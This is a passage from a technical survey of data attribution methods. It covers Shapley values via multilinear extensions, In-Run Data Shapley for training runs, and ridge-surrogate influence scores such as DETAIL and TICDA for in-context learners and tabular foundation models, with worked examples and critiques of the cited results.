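| Gradient at half presence (Banzhaf) | 0.495 | 0.272 |
| Average gradient on the diagonal (Shapley) | 0.495 | 0.333 |

The gradient at full presence is nearly zero because the other points already supply the answer. Most of the Shapley value comes from the part of the diagonal where the other points have low presence. Second derivatives isolate the interactions. With only pairwise interactions, the mixed derivative for points $i$ and $j$ is $b_{ij}$. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes averaging such derivatives along the diagonal to get an interaction index for any value function.

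Owen's formula does not by itself save computation, since $f$ is a sum over all $2^n$ subsets. Some value functions have a short formula for $f$, such as the chance that at least one point supplies the answer. This example is a product game, and *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) computes all the Shapley values of such games in time proportional to $n^2$. For other value functions, *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) uses the probability interpretation. The algorithm picks a $t$, includes each other point with probability $t$, and measures what point $i$ adds. For an in-context learner, each measurement takes two forward passes.

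### Integrated gradients and masked attention

Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. Their formula is also an integral of derivatives along a diagonal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that it is exactly the formula for integrated gradients, given a differentiable function and a chosen baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) connects this formula to ordinary games by showing that the Aumann–Shapley and Shapley attributions are the same for a multilinear function. Integrated gradients applied to Owen's $f$, from the empty context to the full one, therefore give exact Shapley values.

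A backward pass through an in-context learner differentiates a function other than $f$. The masked attention of Liaw and colleagues gives the same predictions as $f$ when every point is either fully present or absent (apart from the empty context, which needs its own definition). But *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) notes that only one multilinear polynomial can match a given set of these predictions, and masked attention, which divides one sum by another, is not a polynomial. In the three-point learner, with point 1 half present and the others fully present, $f$ is 0.3, the average of 0.6 and 0, whereas masked attention predicts 0.429.

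The derivatives also differ. At full presence, those of $f$ are the leave-one-out contributions, while those of masked attention are the removal-weight scores. In the three-point learner, the removal-weight scores add up to 0 because fading all three points together does not change the prediction. The Shapley values add up to 0.1, so multiplying the removal-weight scores by a common factor cannot produce them. Rescaling the leave-one-out contributions could give the right total, but Jia and colleagues proved that the rescaled scores no longer satisfy additivity.

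Presence in masked attention works like a sample weight, which sets how much a row counts relative to the others. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) builds such weights into every attention head of TabPFN-3.5. Halving every weight leaves a weighted average unchanged, but halving every probability in Owen's $f$ halves the expected number of rows in the context.

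According to *OperatorSHAP* (2026), cutting each point into smaller and smaller pieces makes finite Shapley values converge to the Aumann–Shapley value when the game is suitably smooth. The three-point learner is not smooth at the empty context, where its prediction jumps to 0.5. As the pieces get smaller, the values of the individual points grow without limit, though their total stays at 0.1.

With many data sources, a gradient can at least give the right ranking. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) considers a source with $n_i$ data points among $I$ sources of average size $\bar n$. As $I$ grows, the Shapley value of the source approaches

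$$n_i\, c_i\, \frac{H_{I-1}}{I\,\bar n}, \qquad H_{I-1} = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{I-1},$$

where $c_i$ is a first-order term for how much the source's data differ from the rest in a direction that affects the value. The fractions appear because adding a source to $k$ others shifts the overall mix by an amount proportional to $1/k$. Leave-one-out corresponds to the last fraction alone. With 1,000 sources, the Shapley values would therefore be about 7.5 times the leave-one-out contributions, but both would rank the sources by $n_i c_i$.

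### One training step as a game

In model training, contributions are often close to additive because each step changes the weights only slightly. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, used this to compute Shapley values without retraining. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats every training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in that step's batch, $B_t$. The value of a subset is the fall in the query's loss if only that subset contributes to the update:

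$$v_t(S) = L(z_q, \theta_t) - L\Big(z_q,\; \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in S} g_i\Big), \qquad g_i = \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t).$$

An example's score for the run is the sum of its Shapley values over the steps that used it. The scores of all examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss.

For a small learning rate $\eta_t$, the value is approximately $\eta_t \sum_{i \in S} g_q \cdot g_i$, where $g_q$ is the query's gradient. Each example $i$ adds a fixed amount to this sum, so its Shapley value is that amount, $\eta_t\, g_q \cdot g_i$. Adding these products over the training run gives the original form of TracIn, without checkpoints. Wang and colleagues thus show that TracIn scores are Shapley values of a linearised game.

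The next term of the approximation subtracts $\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, u^\top H_q\, u$, where $u$ is the sum of the gradients in $S$ and $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. Multiplying out the sums produces one term for each example alone and one for each pair. Splitting the pair terms equally gives

$$\phi_i \approx \eta_t\, g_q \cdot g_i \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g_i^\top H_q \sum_{j \in B_t} g_j.$$

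The correction lowers the scores of examples that duplicate others in the batch. For example, a model has one weight $\theta$, currently 0, and a query loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$. Two identical examples each move the weight by 0.4. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.18 with one example and to 0.02 with both. The first-order formula gives each example 0.40, for a total of 0.80, although the loss falls by only 0.48. The second-order formula gives each 0.24, the exact Shapley value. Each example's leave-one-out contribution is 0.16.

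The first-order formula overstates the value of duplicates because it uses the gradient at the start of the step, before any example has contributed. A removal-weight score for a context point instead uses the gradient with the whole context present, so it tends to understate their value.

At ordinary learning rates the first-order error is small. Wang and colleagues estimated Shapley values for a batch of 16 texts from GPT-2's training, using 1,000 random orders of the texts. The rank correlation between these estimates and the values from their formulas was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006 and 0.79 at 0.005, a rate unusually high for pretraining. Adding the second-order term made no notable difference to how well the approximation predicted the change in loss. An in-context learner, however, has no learning rate to keep each point's contribution small, and a single row may receive most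 of the attention.

### All the dot products in one backward pass

The formula needs the dot product of the query's gradient with each batch example's gradient. Ordinary training computes only the sum of the examples' gradients. Computing them separately would take one backward pass per example, and for GPT-2 each gradient has 124 million entries.

Wang and colleagues avoid constructing them by adapting a technique from differentially private training. Consider a layer that multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix. For example $i$, let $a_i$ be the layer's input and $d_i$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weight matrix is the outer product $a_i d_i^\top$, the table of all products between an entry of $a_i$ and an entry of $d_i$. The dot product of two such tables splits into two short ones:

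$$\big\langle a_i d_i^\top,\; a_q d_q^\top \big\rangle = (a_i \cdot a_q)\,(d_i \cdot d_q).$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two dot products between vectors of length 1,000 replace one between vectors of length a million. In a language model, each text has these shorter vectors at every token, so the program sums over pairs of token positions.

The procedure puts the query in the same batch as the training examples and runs one backward pass, which computes all the vectors $a$ and $d$ anyway. The program multiplies the short dot products and adds up the results over the layers. It then assembles the weight update from the same vectors, leaving out the query. The second-order correction takes one more backward pass. The researchers measured the number of training texts processed per second for GPT-2 on one A100 processor:

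| Scores computed during training | With the shortcut | With separate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | – |
| First-order | 70.5 | 4.2 |
| Second-order | 34.4 | 1.8 |

Computing first-order scores slows training by about 7%. By these figures, the shortcut is 17 to 19 times as fast as computing separate gradients, though the paper's text gives a speedup of more than 30 times.

### Experiments on pretraining data

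In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and scored the texts by their effect on the Pile's validation set. About 16% had negative second-order values. Some of these were blank or contained only strings of digits. Others looked normal, and the researchers attribute their negative values to differences between the training and validation texts. A new model trained without any of the negative-value texts needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Filtering by influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

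Values also changed during training. For a query about mathematics, general web pages had positive values for the first few steps, then negative values, and finally values near zero. Scientific papers accounted for a much larger share of the value than of the data.

Another experiment used rewritten training texts as queries and checked how highly the scores ranked the original among 320,000 texts. When the query was a close paraphrase, the original ranked first. When it was a new text on a similar topic, the original's average rank was 142 with second-order scores, 292 with influence functions and 20,917 with the keyword search BM25. Wang and colleagues conclude that some copyright owners should receive royalties even for outputs that don't resemble their work. But the ranks come from only three original texts and don't show how large any owner's share would be.

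In a smaller test, the researchers looked for 100 mislabelled images among 1,000 from CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour Shapley formula did best, with an AUC of 0.76, followed by In-Run scores (0.68), influence functions (0.65) and Shapley values estimated from 1,000 retrained models (0.58). In-Run scores were no better than random selection for choosing the best fifth of the images to train on.

### One run rather than learning in general

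Each step's game starts from weights trained on the full dataset, which already reflect what the model learned from loan 17 in earlier steps. Like TracIn scores, In-Run scores therefore explain how one run reduced its loss, but they don't predict the effect of training without the loan. Wang and colleagues recommend retraining-based Shapley values for judging what data contribute to learning in general. In-Run Data Shapley also needs the queries before training starts, unless one saves checkpoints and accepts a less accurate approximation.

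To estimate the effect of a deletion within one run, one has to follow it through the later steps. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, approximate the rise in the final loss when example $i$ is missing from step $t$ by

$$\eta_t\, \nabla L(z_q, \theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\Big] \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t),$$

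where $\theta_T$ are the final weights and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the training loss on batch $k$. In-Run scores have no equivalent of the product in brackets, which describes how later training reduces or redirects the effect. If each later step closes a tenth of the gap that a deletion left, only 0.5% of the gap remains after 50 steps. An early text about quantum computing can thus lose its influence if many similar texts follow.

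The two measures give different results for late training data. Average In-Run values shrink towards zero during training because each step reduces the loss by less. Influence under the deletion formula is high very briefly at the start, low for a long time, and high again near the end, when few steps remain to overwrite an example's effect. Both results can be correct because In-Run values measure progress at each step, while the deletion formula measures the effect on the final model.

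The deletion formula still keeps the rest of the training data fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that this omits part of the effect when a model influences the data it later learns from. For example, a bank's model that decides who gets a loan affects its own future training data, because only approved applicants produce new repayment records.

### Adam and reworded queries

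The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, in which the update is a sum of the examples' gradients. Wang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, a version of the optimiser Adam, but scored the data as if they had used plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's update using a running record of past gradients, so the update is no longer a sum of separate contributions from the examples.

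Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, derived a version that holds this record fixed within each step and multiplies the query's gradient by an example's Adam update instead of the example's gradient. Within a single Adam run, its scores correlated at 0.999 with the measured one-step effects, compared with 0.84 for the original formula. With a linear approximation, the computation needs only one backward pass, and training runs at 95% of its normal speed.

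The paper's abstract emphasises a much lower correlation of 0.11 for scores based on plain gradient descent. That figure compares separate runs with the two optimisers, so it reflects differences between the runs as well as errors in the formula. Shapley values from retraining also correlated at only 0.06 between the optimisers, although noise in the estimates may explain part of the low correlation.

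Tests of how well these methods find a source text give conflicting results. When a query contained a training text word for word, Ding and colleagues' scores gave that text an average rank of 3.4 among about 1,000, compared with 166 for the original formula. Wang and colleagues had earlier applied the original formula to an AdamW-trained model, and it ranked the exact source first among 320,000. The results therefore depend on more than the choice of optimiser.

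Gradient products can also change with the wording of a query. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, made five versions of the same validation examples, with small changes in wording or format, and used each version to select the top 5% of a pool of fine-tuning data. For TracIn and LESS, a related method, the overlap between two selections (the examples in both as a share of those in either) averaged 48% to 49% for one language model and 36% to 40% for another. Using gradients from a single stable layer, combined with a measure of similarity in meaning, raised the averages to 58% and 49%. Gu and colleagues did not test In-Run Data Shapley, but its first-order scores use the same kind of gradient product. The Shapley axioms don't prevent this sensitivity, because they govern how to divide a given value among the data points, and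 rewording the query changes the value itself.

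## How can influence functions work when no weights change?

The influence formula that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks needs parameters that depend on the data. An in-context learner's weights don't depend on the context, so the formula, taken literally, gives every context point an influence of zero. In-context learning does have gradients with respect to its inputs, as removal weights show, but influence functions require a gradient with respect to fitted parameters. Zhou (2024) described this obstacle in a conference presentation of the attribution method DETAIL, saying that in-context learning has no "gradient".

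The solution is to apply the influence formula to a second, much smaller model, called a surrogate. Running the whole context through the in-context learner once gives a vector for each context point at some hidden layer. A ridge regression, which serves as the surrogate, is then fitted to predict the labels from these vectors. Its coefficients depend on every context point, and its Hessian has only a few hundred or a few thousand rows, which is small enough to invert directly.

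The resulting scores have a closed form, and computing them takes one forward pass and some matrix algebra. They don't require a backward pass through the large model because the only derivative is that of the ridge regression. The scores therefore describe the surrogate, and they are informative about the in-context learner only if both use the context points in similar ways.

### Attention as gradient descent

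A theoretical result gives some reason to expect a resemblance. In 2022, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer without softmax can carry out one step of gradient descent on a linear regression. Suppose the context points are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and a linear model $Wx$ starts at $W=0$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ on the average squared error (halved, as is usual) gives the query the prediction

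$$\hat y_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

Linear attention computes the same sum if the keys are the inputs $x_i$ and the values are the labels $y_i$. For example, with context points (1, 1) and (2, 2), a query at 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, the gradient step moves $W$ from 0 to 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 1, so the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3. Attention gives the same prediction, 0.2 × (3 + 12) = 3, without computing $W$.

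The researchers also checked whether training produces such weights. They trained single linear attention layers on random regression tasks, most of them with ten context points and ten input variables. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made almost the same predictions, even for inputs outside the range used in training. Models with two or five layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent, but closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

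The result extends to nonlinear problems. If a feedforward network $m$ processes the points before attention, the attention layer can perform gradient descent on a linear model that takes $m(x)$ as input instead of $x$. This is least squares on internal representations, the same method the surrogates use.

However, the match with gradient descent was weaker when von Oswald and colleagues used softmax attention and layer normalisation, as real transformers do. Their models were small and their regression data had no noise. They also left regularisation of the weights to future work, so the ridge penalty is not part of their theory. The influence formula also assumes that the regression has been fitted to its minimum, whereas a model with a few layers corresponds to only a few steps of gradient descent.

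The gap is wider for language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that even if a transformer can perform gradient descent on its context, training on ordinary text may not produce one that does. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction of von Oswald and colleagues would set more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to zero. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are far less sparse.

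Shen and colleagues also compared the output of LLaMA-7B prompted with up to eight demonstrations to that of the same model fine-tuned on them. In the comparison they show in most detail, which used four demonstrations from a news dataset, the ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the demonstrations in different orders. The effect of order is itself an objection to equating prompting with gradient descent, since gradient descent on a whole batch ignores the order of the data.

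These objections are weaker for tabular foundation models, whose developers train them specifically to predict from labelled context rows. Row order also has little or no effect on their predictions.

A more recent theory describes a weight change that is exact for any context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by a feedforward network with first weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a query when one part of the context is missing, and $a + \delta$ the output with the full context. Adding

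$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

to $W$ makes up for the missing part exactly, because $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \delta)$. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to all positions in the sequence, to later blocks and to layer normalisation.

Using this update as the parameter change that influence functions lack doesn't save computation, because finding $\Delta W$ for loan 17 requires $\delta$, and finding $\delta$ requires running the layer without loan 17. The update also differs from query to query. Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never computes it, and that it generally resembles gradient descent only because any sequence of additive changes can be written in that form. Neither theory shows that a ridge regression will predict the effects of deletion, so this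 has to be measured.

### DETAIL

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed *DETAIL* for language-model prompts. It appears to be the first general attribution method of this kind, though in the same year Vinay M. S., Minh-Hao Van and Xintao Wu also computed influence on a small classifier fitted to embeddings, in order to select demonstrations. Because a demonstration consists of many tokens, *DETAIL* represents it by the hidden state at the last token before its label, usually in a middle layer. These hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so with perhaps 20 demonstrations, many different sets of coefficients fit the labels perfectly, but the ridge penalty makes the solution unique.

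Let $m_i$ be the vector for demonstration $i$, $\beta$ the fitted coefficients, and $r_i = m_i^\top\beta - y_i$ the residual, which is the surrogate's prediction minus the label. Apart from a constant factor, the DETAIL score of demonstration $i$ for query $q$ is

$$\big[m_q r_q + \lambda\beta\big]^\top H^{-1}\big[m_i r_i + \lambda\beta\big], \qquad H = \sum_j m_j m_j^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A high score means that the demonstration helps the query. Using the demonstration as its own query gives its self-influence. To speed up the inversion of $H$, a random projection reduces the vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 1,000, which makes the computation about ten times as fast.

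Zhou and colleagues replaced the class names with arbitrary letters, so that the models had to learn the labels' meanings from the prompt. They first removed ten of 20 demonstrations. When Llama-2-13b sorted news stories into four categories, its accuracy was 26% without the ten highest-scoring demonstrations, 50% without a random ten and 60% without the ten lowest-scoring ones. When they corrupted the labels of ten demonstrations instead of removing them, accuracy was 17.5%, 38.5% and 56.5%, respectively.

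These scores use the query's correct answer, so they may simply favour demonstrations that share it. In an example with handwritten digits, removing the five highest-scoring images took out most of those from the query's class. The curation experiment avoids this problem by computing scores on 20 validation examples and measuring accuracy on separate test queries. Removing ten of 20 demonstrations gave these accuracies:

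| Dataset | Open model, DETAIL | Open model, random | GPT-3.5, DETAIL | GPT-3.5, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences (Subj) | 74.7% | 65.4% | 84.2% | 66.0% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 60.7% | 46.9% | 81.2% | 61.8% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 55.5% | 45.7% | 69.0% | 42.0% |
| News stories (AG News) | 41.2% | 37.9% | 51.5% | 44.7% |

OpenAI doesn't give users access to GPT-3.5's hidden states, so the researchers took the scores from Vicuna-7b, an open model. On GPT-3.5, removing demonstrations by these scores beat random removal by an average of 17.9 percentage points. This transfer is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the scores show how a particular model uses its prompt, because scores that carry over to a different model probably reflect qualities of the demonstrations themselves, such as whether their labels are correct.

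Self-influence helped find mislabelled demonstrations. The researchers corrupted four of 20 labels, then checked the demonstrations in descending order of self-influence. They found the errors much earlier in the order than with leave-one-out, which was close to random. Self-influence also took about a tenth of the time. The comparison somewhat favours DETAIL, since self-influence measures how well a demonstration's own label fits, while leave-one-out measured the change in the model's loss on its output.

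Ordering also matters in prompts. On Vicuna-7b, a corrupted demonstration did more harm in the middle of the prompt than at either end. Reordering demonstrations by self-influence raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points when all labels were correct and by 2.3 to 3.0 points when three were wrong. For two of the three datasets, the two demonstrations with the highest self-influence went first and the rest followed in ascending order, while for the third the whole prompt was in descending order. On GPT-3.5, reordering raised accuracy by two to three points when three labels were wrong but made almost no difference when all labels were correct.

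DETAIL's results were inconsistent on Mamba-2.8b, a language model with a different architecture. On two datasets, it found corrupted labels no better than random checking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may be too small to form a good internal optimiser. The theory also wasn't designed for this architecture, which could also explain the failure, and we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

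### TICDA's score

TICDA (tabular in-context data attribution) applies the same idea to tables, but its regression usually has more data than coefficients. Benihaddadene and colleagues use up to 4,096 rows, and TabICLv2 represents each row with 512 numbers.

Let $M$ be the matrix whose rows are the context rows' representations, and let $Y$ hold their labels, with one column per class and a 1 in the column of the correct class. The surrogate's coefficients $\hat B$ minimise

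$$J(B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert MB - Y\rVert_F^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert B\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The solution is $\hat B = H^{-1}M^\top Y$ with $H = M^\top M + \lambda I$. The residual $r_i = \hat B^\top m_i - y_i$ is now a vector with one entry per class.

To derive the score, give row $i$ the weight $1+\epsilon$ instead of 1. The coefficients then satisfy

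$$(H + \epsilon\, m_i m_i^\top)\,\hat B_\epsilon = M^\top Y + \epsilon\, m_i y_i^\top.$$

Differentiating at $\epsilon = 0$ gives $d\hat B_\epsilon/d\epsilon = -H^{-1}m_i r_i^\top$. The chain rule converts this into the rate at which the query's squared-error loss falls as row $i$ gains weight:

$$s_{iq} = \big(m_q^\top H^{-1} m_i\big)\,\big(r_q^\top r_i\big).$$

This is also the initial rate at which the loss rises as a removal weight fades the row out. The first factor measures how similar the row and the query are under the surrogate, with more weight on similarity in directions that few other rows share. The second factor is positive when the surrogate overestimates both or underestimates both. If it underestimates the risk for a past loan and for the applicant, giving the loan more weight raises both predictions and reduces both errors. A row that the surrogate fits perfectly has no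 influence on any query.

Using a row as its own query gives its self-influence,

$$T_i = h_i\,\lVert r_i\rVert^2, \qquad h_i = m_i^\top H^{-1}m_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the row's leverage. As before, a large value points to a possible labelling error. For choosing which rows to keep, Benihaddadene and colleagues instead average $s_{iq}$ over a set of labelled queries. They call this query-influence and remove the rows where it is lowest.

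In a small example, nine loans look identical to the model, so each has the representation 1. One defaulted (label 1) and the other eight were repaid (label 0). With $\lambda = 1$, $H = 9 + 1 = 10$ and the predicted risk is 1/10. The defaulted loan has a residual of −0.9, a leverage of 0.1 and a self-influence of 0.081, while each repaid loan has a self-influence of only 0.001. For a similar applicant who later repaid, the defaulted loan's query-influence is −0.009, because it raised the predicted risk of someone who repaid.

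Once $H^{-1}$ has been computed, scoring another query takes only a few dot products, whereas backpropagation needs another backward pass. A bank can therefore get self-influence for all its loans from a single forward pass. It can also score an applicant whose outcome is unknown by using the change in the surrogate's prediction instead of the change in loss.

### Leverage and exact deletion

The score is still only a derivative. For ridge regression, though, the exact effect of deletion also has a closed form. If removal weight $t$ fades out row $i$ while the representations stay the same, the coefficients change by

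$$\hat B(t) - \hat B = \frac{t}{1 - t h_i}\,H^{-1}m_i r_i^\top.$$

Setting $t=1$ deletes the row. With $a_{qi} = m_q^\top H^{-1}m_i$, the query's loss rises by

$$\Delta_{iq} = \frac{s_{iq}}{1-h_i} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{qi}}{1-h_i}\right)^{2}\lVert r_i\rVert^2.$$

The first term divides the score by $1-h_i$, the same kind of correction that the attention learner needed for a large attention share. The second term arises because squared error is not linear in the prediction, and it matters most when the surrogate's prediction for the query is already close to the truth. In the nine-loan example, deleting the defaulted loan lowers the loss by 0.005 for the applicant who repaid, whereas the score predicts a drop of 0.009. If deletion shifts a prediction past the true answer by more than the original error, the loss rises even though the score predicts a drop.

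For self-influence, the two terms combine into a single correction factor:

$$\Delta_{ii} = T_i\,\frac{1 - h_i/2}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

| Leverage $h_i$ | Factor for the first term, $1/(1-h_i)$ | Factor for self-influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 |

The defaulted loan has a leverage of 0.1 and a self-influence of 0.081. Multiplying the self-influence by the factor gives 0.095. Refitting without the loan confirms this: the loan's predicted risk drops to 0 and its loss rises by 0.095, from 0.405 to 0.5.

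The correction can change a ranking. Suppose one row has a leverage of 0.1 and a squared residual of 0.9, and another has a leverage of 0.4 and a squared residual of 0.2. The first-order score wrongly ranks the first row higher, with a self-influence of 0.09 compared with 0.08 for the second. Deleting the first row raises its own loss by 0.106, while deleting the second raises its own loss by 0.178.

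Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and sum to less than the number of dimensions $d$, so the average leverage of $n$ rows is below $d/n$. Benihaddadene and colleagues argue that this makes the correction negligible for most rows of a large table. The bound alone doesn't guarantee this, since with 512 dimensions and 4,096 rows it is 0.125, and a leverage of 0.125 gives a self-influence factor of 1.22. The true average may be much lower, because the penalty reduces leverages and rows often vary mainly in a few directions. With fewer rows than dimensions, as in prompts, leverages can approach 1 and the first-order score can be far too small.

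The exact formula uses the same inverse, residuals and leverages as the score, so we have little need to accept this error. Setting $t=-1$ gives the effect of adding a row instead of deleting one. Benihaddadene and colleagues use this to choose which unlabelled rows to label.

### Keeping the representations fixed

The formula is exact only for the surrogate, which keeps representations fixed. In the full model, deleting a loan also changes the vectors for the remaining loans and the query. Updating them would take a new forward pass for every deletion, and that pass could be used to measure the model's own loss directly. TICDA therefore leaves these changes out, while a backward pass through the full model includes them.

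Benihaddadene and colleagues measured how much TabICL's representations move. On four datasets, they deleted 16 rows one at a time from contexts of different sizes and ran the model again after each deletion. Half of the 16 rows had corrupted labels. The typical (median) change, relative to the length of the vector, was as follows:

| Context rows | Change in the remaining rows | Change in the queries |
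|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.90% | 2.93% |
| 1,024 | 1.73% | 1.71% |
| 2,048 | 0.89% | 0.88% |
| 4,096 | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| 8,192 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

The neglected change roughly halves whenever the context doubles, and the paper concludes that the approximation is reasonable for large contexts. But the effect of deleting one row also shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. When the context grows from 512 to 4,096 rows, the neglected change becomes six times smaller, while the effect the score is meant to estimate may become about eight times smaller. The percentages therefore don't show that the neglected part is a small share of the total effect, or that this share falls as tables grow. The neglected change was also 1.6 to 1.8 times as large when the deleted row had a corrupted label, which is the kind of row an error search is meant to find.

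A more direct test would delete a row, recompute all the representations, refit the surrogate and compare the change in its loss with the change predicted by the fixed-representation formula. Any difference would come from the representations alone. Comparing the refitted surrogate's change in loss with the model's own leave-one-out effect would show how much error comes from using a surrogate. Benihaddadene and colleagues define both comparisons but report no results for them.

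### Does the model read its representations linearly?

Ridge regression is a more natural stand-in for some tabular models than for others. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied how several of these models turn representations into predictions on 49 classification datasets. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averaged the final representations of each class and assigned the query to the class with the nearest average. A linear classifier on those representations reached 85.9% accuracy, close to the model's own 86.4%.

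TabPFNv2 behaves more like a weighted vote. At one late layer, its attention concentrates on a handful of rows, and a vote by their labels reproduces most of its predictions. When the researchers made that layer's attention uniform, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%. A linear classifier on the model's final representations reached 61.7%, compared with 85.4% for the model. A classifier at the late layer reached 78%, but one at the layer before it reached 47%. A surrogate for TabPFNv2 would therefore depend heavily on the choice of layer, and the formula for a single attention average might describe the model better than ridge regression does.

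TICDA uses TabICLv2's representations from before the layers that do most of the in-context learning. Biloš and colleagues found that a linear classifier at this point already reaches 81.2%. But forcing uniform attention in all 12 later layers lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, and a surrogate fitted before those layers can't capture what a row contributes through them. Even a surrogate as accurate as TabICLv2 might give rows different influence, because two models can make the same predictions while relying on different rows.

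### The dispute over the penalty

TICDA's score is DETAIL's score without the two $\lambda\beta$ terms. Benihaddadene and colleagues argue that these terms make DETAIL measure a different quantity. An influence function estimates the effect of removing one point's loss from the objective. In TICDA that loss is the point's squared error, so removing it leaves the other points and the penalty in place. DETAIL counts the whole penalty as part of each point's loss, although the fitted objective contains it only once, so removing one point also removes the penalty for all the others.

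The consequence is easy to see in the gradients. At the minimum, all the gradients and the penalty term add up to zero, so

$$m_i r_i + \lambda\beta = -\sum_{j\neq i} m_j r_j.$$

The gradient that DETAIL assigns to a point is minus the sum of the gradients of all the other points. With only two context points, each one gets the self-influence that TICDA would give the other, so DETAIL ranks the point with the smaller TICDA self-influence first, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

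Larger contexts don't always reverse the ranking. The nine-loan example gives these self-influences:

| Method and penalty | Defaulted loan | Each repaid loan |
|---|---|---|
| TICDA, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.081 | 0.001 |
| DETAIL, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| TICDA, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.0472 | 0.0001 |
| DETAIL, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.0093 | 0.0176 |

Both methods single out the defaulted loan with the weaker penalty, but DETAIL ranks it last with the stronger one. More data doesn't fix this, because $\lambda\beta$ stays about the same size as the table grows. With 900 loans, 100 of them defaults, the reversal at $\lambda = 10$ is even stronger. The threshold depends on the scale of the representations, so these values of $\lambda$ don't apply directly to real models.

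This happens because DETAIL's loss contains a full penalty for every demonstration, but its regression is fitted with a single penalty in total. Dividing the added term by the number of demonstrations removes the mismatch, and the defaulted loan in the example ranks first again.

The penalty problem affects scores for a separate query less, because the $\lambda\beta$ in a demonstration's gradient adds the same amount to every demonstration's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Only the $\lambda\beta$ in the query's gradient can alter the order, and its effect is small when the surrogate's error on the query is large by comparison. The problem therefore matters more for DETAIL's experiments on label errors and ordering, which used self-influence, than for those on removal, curation and transfer.

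This makes the label-error results puzzling. The experiments used $\lambda = 10^{-9}$ and far more dimensions than demonstrations. If the representations are linearly independent, $m_i^\top H^{-1}m_j$ is almost zero for any two different demonstrations, and each DETAIL self-score is nearly the sum of the other demonstrations' self-influence. The ranking should therefore be the reverse of TICDA's, yet the highest scores did find the corrupted labels. Rounding may be the reason. The exact residuals are on the order of $\lambda$, and 32-bit arithmetic can't resolve such small differences between numbers near 1, so the computed scores may not follow the formula.

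In their benchmark on tables, Benihaddadene and colleagues ran DETAIL with $\lambda = 10$, ten times the largest value that Zhou and colleagues report using. They didn't test DETAIL with only the penalty terms removed. The algebra shows that the penalty can reverse a ranking, but not how much of DETAIL's poor performance on tables is due to the penalty.

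## How well do the fast scores agree with removal on tables?

Benihaddadene and colleagues compared TICDA with the effects of actual deletions on 38 classification datasets from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tasks. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) reports that TabArena's curators tried to exclude datasets with mislabelled targets or duplicate rows. Any errors a researcher plants in such data therefore probably make up most of the errors in it. Excluding duplicates also helps leave-one-out, because they are its main weakness.

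Each context had at most 4,096 rows, and the researchers corrupted the labels of a fifth of them. They tested TabDPT and TabICLv2 using two measures. Faithfulness is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the measured leave-one-out effects. The label-error AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random corrupted row above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model and method | Faithfulness | Label-error AUC | Correlation from label errors alone |
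|---|---|---|---|
| TabDPT: leave-one-out | – | 0.90 | – |
| TabDPT: DemoShapley | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
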